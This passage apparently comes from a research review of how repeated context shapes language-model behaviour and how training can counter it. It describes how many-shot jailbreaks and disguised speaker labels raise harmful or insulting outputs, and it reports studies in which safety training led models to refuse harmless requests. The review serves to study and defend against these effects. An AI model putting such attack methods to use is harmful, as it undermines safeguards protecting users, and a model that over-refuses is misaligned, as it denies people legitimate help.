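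A better test keeps the question fixed and compares the model's responses when it had just shown the behaviour with its responses when it had not. Simhi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B. Their figures give totals of 1.05 and 1.17 on the two sets of refusal questions, 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for hallucination. The model's earlier behaviour still had an effect, but for refusal the effect was much smaller than the main results suggest.

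The study also compared the models' average internal states. Those for refusing and not refusing pointed in directions 34 to 67 degrees apart, while those for true and false answers were only 6 to 14 degrees apart. Behaviours with a larger angle tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, although a correlation can't establish that the angle causes the persistence.

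Editing the history gives clearer causal evidence. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. They then fabricated histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. With length held fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

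Each answer counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the extra mistakes were not just old errors carried forward. One interpretation is that a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes a more likely continuation. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

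If a model's earlier replies can mislead it, a chat program might get better responses by leaving them out of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. They changed the conversation history in several ways and had GPT-5 compare each new response with the one based on the full history.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better responses than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything. Removing all the assistant's replies, but none of the user's messages, slightly reduced quality in the main test, and deleting the entire history reduced it substantially. So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense by themselves.

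In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original conversation logs, not from the models being tested. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, removing those replies often made little difference to quality.

Huang and colleagues also looked for cases in which GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. An automatic judge found them in 14.3% of turns. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and then asked for another method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, which introduced a bug. The most common problem was that the model kept using its earlier approach after the user asked for something different.

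To check whether length caused the problems, the researchers took the turns with the three most common ones and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All the problems disappeared, so length alone did not cause them. But this is a weak test of other explanations, since a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested models on mathematics problems whose details the user revealed over four to nine messages. They solved fewer problems when their own earlier replies stayed in the context.

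| Model | User's messages only | With the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 6% |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. Mistral's failures look like copying of a fixed string. A model had to end each reply with a line stating that it needed more information until it was ready to answer. With those replies in its context, Mistral tended to repeat the line after the last message, even though it then had everything it needed. The replies also made the context longer, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole loss to their content.

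*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers followed their preceding response about as closely when its reasoning was wrong as when it was right. This helps explain why removing earlier replies has mixed results, since it discards useful work along with mistakes.

Agents benefit from shorter histories too. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening the transcript in eight environments, including mazes and online shopping. "Periodic clearing" lets the transcript grow to twelve rounds and then deletes all but the last round. The table shows average scores out of 100.

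| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Periodic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Clearing the history worked at least as well as summarizing it, which suggests that much of the benefit of a summary comes from omitting parts of the history. Keeping the full history still worked best for GPT-4o-mini in two of the eight environments.

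These treatments removed both the model's actions and the environment's responses, so we can't tell from the scores which did the harm. Attention patterns suggest it was the actions. As the history grew, the models attended more to their own earlier replies but not to the user's messages. Much of the attention to earlier replies went to matching positions. For example, the tenth token of a new reply attended to tokens around the tenth position of earlier ones. Wan and colleagues interpret this as the model imitating its own replies, treating them as examples to follow.

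### Earlier replies and the system prompt

The same imitation can weaken a system prompt. Suppose the system prompt requires capital letters, the user asks for lower case, and the model follows the user. Its reply becomes an example of lower-case writing, and each further lower-case reply adds another. Wan and colleagues also found that the share of attention on the system prompt shrank as the conversation grew.

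*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of a model's earlier replies by replacing them in conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt. Models followed the system prompt more often when a neutral sentence replaced each earlier reply, and most often when the replacement was a reply to a version of the user's message without the conflicting demands. Those replacements were ordinary replies, not short filler, so a shorter context can't explain the whole improvement.

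The researchers then proposed a method, also called IHDec, that corrects the balance between roles while the model writes, without any training. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The program computes the next-token probabilities with the full prompt, then again with each role's text hidden. The difference between the two distributions measures that role's influence. The measure used, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if they are identical and at most ln 2.
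2. If a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one, the program compares the probabilities without the lower role to those without the higher role.
3. It adds a scaled version of the difference between their logarithms to the model's logits. The correction gets 3% weaker with each token.

In the example about capital letters, suppose "THE" has a probability of 0.9 without the user's text and 0.01 without the system prompt, while "the" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 respectively. The log ratios are ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 for "THE" and ln(0.05/0.9) = −2.9 for "the", so the correction favours capitals.

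The influence measure is an imperfect test for disobedience. The user's message usually contains the request, so hiding it can change the output drastically even if the model is following the system prompt. The measure still helps decide when to correct the model. When instructions conflicted over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B followed the right instructions 51% of the time if the measure triggered the correction, compared with 34% if the program applied the correction at every token.

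Without IHDec, the Llama model's rate for those multi-turn conflicts was 31%. For conflicts within a single turn, the rate was 15% without IHDec and 52% with it. The unmodified model thus did better over several turns than in one, which doesn't fit the idea that obedience always declines as a conversation gets longer. The comparison isn't quite even, because in some of the longer conversations the user contradicted the system prompt only in earlier turns. Two Qwen3 models did show a decline, from 31% in a single turn to 23% over several, and from 28% to 26%.

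Liu and colleagues also extended some single-turn tests in which a tool's output contained conflicting instructions. IHDec raised Llama's average success from 7% to only 23%.

IHDec roughly doubles generation time and requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies don't usually give to customers of closed models. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on prompts with compatible instructions from 85% to 80%. In conflicts over several turns, it raised the same model's score from 26% to 42%, but a version trained to rank instructions by source reached 52% without IHDec.

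## Can training make a model less sensitive to repetition?

If training only raises the intercept of the power law, a longer prompt can still restore the unwanted behaviour. A flatter slope would protect the model against longer prompts, because each further example would restore less of that behaviour.

### Ordinary post-training raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during supervised training on conversations, and then during reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, harmless and honest replies, to see whether its intercept or its exponent changed. They tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of insulting replies to harmless questions. During reinforcement learning, they also tracked the NLL of harmful answers to requests about deception.

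Both kinds of training raised the intercept, and neither reduced the slope. The model became less likely to insult someone who asked a single question, but additional examples raised the probability of an insult as quickly as before.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability, much as changing the sampling temperature would. That alone could raise the NLL of text the model wouldn't write itself, so the researchers recalculated the NLL at several temperatures. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve by only a small fraction of the amount that reinforcement learning had raised it.

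A higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because the number of examples an attacker needs grows exponentially with the intercept. But an attacker can lower the intercept in other ways. When Anil and colleagues combined the examples with a different kind of jailbreak, the probability of a harmful answer rose at every prompt length they tested.

### Training on the attack itself

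Ordinary post-training isn't aimed at prompts full of misbehaviour, so Anil and colleagues also trained models on such prompts. For supervised training, they built prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. They then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples.

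The intercept rose again, but the slope barely changed even after about a billion tokens of training. The curve's lower limit, K, didn't change significantly either, so there was no sign of a floor that would protect the model regardless of prompt length.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten examples. Harmful answers earned low rewards and became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but adding examples still raised their probability at the same rate as before training. Changing the share of attacks in the training prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

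The supervised training did flatten one curve, though not the intended one. After enough training, harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely. This looks like a loss of in-context learning, and Anil and colleagues describe it as the model no longer benefiting from the examples. But the training may have taught the model to predict this kind of answer without any examples, which left the examples little to add. Anil and colleagues would have needed to test the model on an unrelated task that it could learn only from its prompt to find out whether the loss was general.

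Anil and colleagues leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different training method might work, but they expect it to be hard to find one that doesn't damage the model in other ways.

### What post-training changes in the Bayesian formula

In the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues, training could lower the prior of an unwanted task or change how well the model predicts examples of that task. Lowering the prior only delays the change of behaviour, as in the earlier worked example.

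One experiment tested this on small models trained on text from five random symbol generators. Each model was fine-tuned on one generator, with between 1% and 100% as much data as five passes through the original training set, and then prompted with samples from the other four. A small amount of fine-tuning sharply raised the model's prior for that generator but left its knowledge of the others mostly intact, so examples in the prompt could still get it to predict their text. With enough fine-tuning, that knowledge also weakened. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened.

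Preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO) had a broader effect. It changed the models' predictions for all five generators and made them worse at predicting the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap in probability between the better and the worse response, and the gap can grow while both become less likely. DPO also changed the shape of the curves, and every formula fitted them less well, so the fitted priors are less reliable here.

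Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developers' instruction tuning. The tuned model had lower priors for harmful answers and for three unpleasant personas, but with enough examples in the prompt, the posterior for each of these behaviours still approached its maximum. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on post-training, relative to pretraining, to change that knowledge.

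Part of this result comes from the formula, which lets evidence accumulate without limit, so the posterior for a task must approach one if the examples favour that task at all. The stronger evidence is that the unwanted behaviour returned within the model's real context window. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the formula fits answers to harmful requests poorly in some other models.

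### A study that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a different conclusion after a modest amount of training. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some were attacks in which an assistant answers 8 to 49 harmful questions or insults the user 8 to 65 times. In each attack, the final reply breaks the pattern with a refusal or a polite answer.

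The researchers computed the training loss only on that last reply, so the model practised recovering from the bad replies but never writing them. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve its conversational skills, and a few number-sequence puzzles that it could solve only by learning from examples.

They also combined fine-tuning with a defence outside the model. A company that hosts a model can strip the special markers for "user" and "assistant" from customers' input. An attacker can still write a fake conversation, but has to make up other labels for the speakers. To prepare the model for this, half the attacks in the fine-tuning data used made-up labels.

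The table shows the slope of the NLL curve per doubling of the number of examples, on a logarithmic scale. A negative slope means that adding examples makes the bad reply more likely.

| Test set | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
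| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Without either defence, the slopes for harmful questions were the steepest in their rows, and the slope for insults was −0.013. Fine-tuning removed the downward slope in three of the four sets, including those from both sources that the model had not trained on. Oddly, the set that kept a negative slope came from the same source as the training questions.

A positive slope means more bad examples make a bad reply less likely. One explanation is that the model has learned to treat a long run of misbehaviour as a sign of an attack. If so, the examples still influence which task it selects, but they now make it more likely to refuse.

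The model's actual replies also changed. The next table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 examples, or after 28 examples for the third source.

| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
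| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Each set had 100 test prompts, so differences of one or two points mean little. GPT-4 Turbo, the second judge, gave similar figures except for insults with the markers stripped, where it rated 54% of replies inappropriate, compared with the first judge's 73%.

For the set that kept its slope, bad replies seem to begin when the NLL falls to about 1 nat per token. Ackerman and Panickssery expect the fine-tuned model to reach this level at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This estimate is very rough because, given the reported intercept, the confidence interval for the slope allows anything from about 200 to about 2,200 examples. Even the higher figure would fit in many current context windows.

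### How much does stripping the markers help?

Stripping the markers stopped nearly all harmful answers in this model without any training, but it is unlikely to work as well in every model. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the intercept of the curve but not its slope, and they seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because post-training had covered only the standard labels.

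They also studied how a model interprets unfamiliar labels. They recorded how its internal activity differed between ordinary user and assistant markers, then replaced the markers with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within a few turns, the activity at these words resembled the activity at the real markers. The model had inferred from context which word stood for which speaker.

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B resisted the disguised attacks partly because it was too weak to interpret the new labels. If so, stripping the markers would give a more capable model less protection, and fine-tuning would matter more.

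Another attempted defense added a "user" or "assistant" direction to the model's internal activity to mark who wrote each piece of text. Weak versions had no effect, and strong ones disrupted both the attack and the model's normal use of context. Fine-tuning with these markings never reliably outperformed fine-tuning alone.

### What the flatter slope costs

The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, it saw strings of ones and zeros paired with the words "odds" and "evens", without an explanation, and had to continue the pattern. With up to 64 examples, it performed essentially as well as before training. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the training data included number puzzles meant to preserve this ability and the test covered only one further task.

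The model also did not become overcautious. On OR-Bench, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, it refused fewer harmless requests than before and refused harmful ones at least as often. Its average score for general conversation on MT-Bench fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

The clearest drawback of the fine-tuning appeared in long, friendly conversations. In comparisons based on real chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. The two models' replies were equally appropriate when judged one at a time. The fine-tuned model's replies were less explanatory and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

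One variant of the training also computed the loss on some of the misbehaving assistant's replies, on the theory that this would help the model tell real assistant text from fake. It flattened the slopes remarkably well, and the model passed the other tests, but the researchers rejected it as too risky because it trained the model to predict harmful text.

Other safety training has had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested two methods, MTSA and MUSE, which train models to resist attacks spread over several turns. With 32 harmful examples, MTSA cut the rate of harmful answers from 63.5% to 28.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. The model's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 31.3 with MTSA and to 32.1 with MUSE. After MUSE training, it also refused 28% of harmless prompts on XSTest, up from 9%. The harmful-answer rates were compared at only one number of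 examples, so they can't show whether the training affected the intercept or the slope.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Ackerman and Panickssery report that their fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set unless the training data included attacks with made-up speaker labels. Varied labels may force a model to recognize the pattern of misbehaviour itself instead of learning to react to a single format.

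Another possible explanation is the length of the prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on at least 8 examples and tested on up to 48, and almost none of their tests was longer than the longest attacks in training. A model trained to refuse after 10, 20 and 40 bad examples should have a flat curve over that range, but that doesn't show what happens at 400. Length probably isn't the full explanation, because Anil and colleagues report no flattening even at the lengths they trained on.

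The models also differed. Llama 3.1, unlike Claude 2.0, had reportedly already been trained against the attack, and the steeper slopes of larger models may be harder to remove.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downward again in longer prompts, but they doubt it because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as they increased the number of examples into the hundreds. However, Anil and colleagues tested models without the new training, and a curve that training has flattened over a limited range may behave differently. Ackerman and Panickssery report that their model's context window is limited to 8,192 tokens. Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a much longer test seems possible.

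The evidence so far indicates only that fine-tuning can make a small model less sensitive to repetition, at the prompt lengths it was trained on, without an obvious loss of in-context learning. These studies did not test whether the same method works for a large model with hundreds of thousands of tokens of context.

### Penalizing repeated sentences

Training can also target verbatim repetition. Xu and colleagues developed a method called DITTO to break the loops described earlier. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the context, and train the model to find each copy less likely than the one before. For each token, the loss is:

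loss = −log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|)

Here Pₙ is the token's probability in the nth repetition, and Pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous one. The loss is lowest when Pₙ equals λPₙ₋₁. With λ set to 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.4 in one repetition should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. Half the training updates use this loss and half use ordinary text, so the model can still learn useful repetition, such as the reuse of names.

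Under greedy decoding, the percentage of duplicate sentences in the output fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the percentage of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%. The figures for human text are 0.01% and 1.1%. The model also predicted ordinary text slightly better, with its average negative log-likelihood falling from 3.25 to 3.19 nats per word.

More importantly, training with DITTO reversed the self-reinforcement effect, so the probability of another copy dropped rapidly as the number of copies grew. Two older methods, which penalize any token that has already appeared in the context, reduced looping but left self-reinforcement in place. An extended version of one of them almost eliminated duplicate sentences, but the model's output often had little to do with its prompt.

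Xu and colleagues didn't test how DITTO affects in-context learning. Its penalty applies to whole sentences repeated back to back, which useful examples seldom contain, so the harm may be small. The harm could be larger where repetition is the right answer. An agent whose connection has dropped should send the same call again, and a list of labelled examples may need the same label many times in a row. Because the penalty applies to repeated sentences, DITTO would probably do little against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the sentences all differ and only the behaviour repeats.

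### Can a model learn from examples without copying?

A more drastic approach is to discourage copying from the start. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained 1-billion-parameter models with a method called HAPAX, which excludes from the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted. A token is excluded if it and the one before it have already appeared together in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" would not count. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens in the training text.

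At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random sequences repeated once was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. To check whether this was only because HAPAX had less to learn from, the researchers trained another model with the same number of positions excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

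HAPAX could still learn from examples. The researchers tested 34 tasks in which the model must come up with the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. Average accuracy was 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently gotten some answers right by reusing answers in the prompt.

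Comparing the two models helps settle how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads strongly matched earlier text at some point in training, and this behavior appeared suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did so, and its matching developed gradually. Yet both models began to learn from examples at about the same point in training. Of the ten HAPAX heads that matched earlier text best, six lowered the probability of the token they found.

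However, models trained with HAPAX did worse on nearly all the tasks that require picking an answer out of the prompt. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4% when the right answer could appear among the examples. Users often want a model to take its answer from the prompt when they give it labelled examples and ask it to label another. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76 nats per token, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so the HAPAX model gave the correct token only about a third as much probability on average.

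Two methods covered earlier, pruning the neurons behind copying errors and giving a model a separate copying component, also treat copying as distinct from learning a task. The HAPAX results support that distinction, but they also imply a limit to what such methods can do for safety. A model has to generate a harmful answer to a new question rather than copy it, as it does with the name of a capital, so a model that can't copy well might still learn from its prompt to misbehave. Şahin and colleagues didn't test this.

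### Training a model to ignore part of its prompt

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not its prompt contains irrelevant text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Both start with a clean prompt and a second prompt that wraps the same request in extra text, such as a role-playing scenario.

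In the first version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

loss = −log P(answer to the clean prompt | wrapped prompt)

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words. It penalizes the squared difference between these activations at the final tokens that the prompts share.

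If the extra text consisted of harmful examples and the training fully succeeded, the slope would be zero, because the answer would no longer depend on the examples. But a model trained this way on every kind of example could not learn from examples at all. If a prompt contained sums whose answers were all one too high, the model would still use ordinary addition for the next sum. Developers therefore have to choose which kinds of context the model should ignore, and the result depends on how well the model generalizes from those choices.

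Irpan and colleagues trained each model on 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts, depending on the model. In each pair, the model had refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. Some of the wrapped prompts hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones. BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. The researchers didn't measure how the success rate changes with the number of examples, so the result doesn't directly show whether BCT affects that slope.

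The BCT model resisted more jailbreaks than the ACT model, but it also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two sets of attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. The BCT model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests and the ACT model 88.3%. Combining the methods gave about the same results as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues made no attempt to prevent the wrongful refusals, but they expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce them.

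They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt. They found little damage to general knowledge but didn't test whether the models could still learn a new task from examples, which is where this kind of damage would likely appear.

Consistency training also assumes that the model's response to the clean prompt is good. If it isn't, the method trains the model to respond badly to more prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites 2026 work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only requests that the model had originally refused.

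### Training a model to rank its sources

A model that ranks instructions by source needs to discount examples only when they conflict with a higher-ranked instruction. In principle, repeating the examples then makes no difference in these conflicts.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a set of tasks for teaching this through reinforcement learning. It uses the ranking described earlier, with tool output last. Each task has a high-ranking instruction and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. The program must remain valid whatever the lower-ranking messages contain, so that an adversary can keep generating harder conflicts as the model trains.

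*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead trains models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before they answer. The training data includes both compatible and conflicting messages. The compatible pairs help preserve useful behaviour, since a model trained only on conflicts could score well by ignoring the user.

Ordinary programs can also generate the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of conflicting instructions for processing a piece of text. A separate program follows each instruction to produce a response, and the model learns to prefer one response over the other.

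These methods should reduce in-context learning less than consistency training does, because they give the model no reason to discount a user's examples unless a higher-ranking message conflicts with them. But they leave a gap when the examples conflict with a rule that isn't in the prompt, because the model can't use the rule's source to rank it above the examples. This can happen in many-shot jailbreaking, where the examples conflict with the model's safety training. Developers can partly close this gap with a system message, as Liu and colleagues did when they labelled reckless advice as untrusted evidence.

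Ranking also becomes harder as the number of sources grows. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels of priority. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the levels increased, although the number of instructions it should end up following stayed the same. The prompts with more levels also contained more instructions and more conflicts, from no conflicts at 6 levels to as many as 11 at 12 levels, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. More reasoning alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem.
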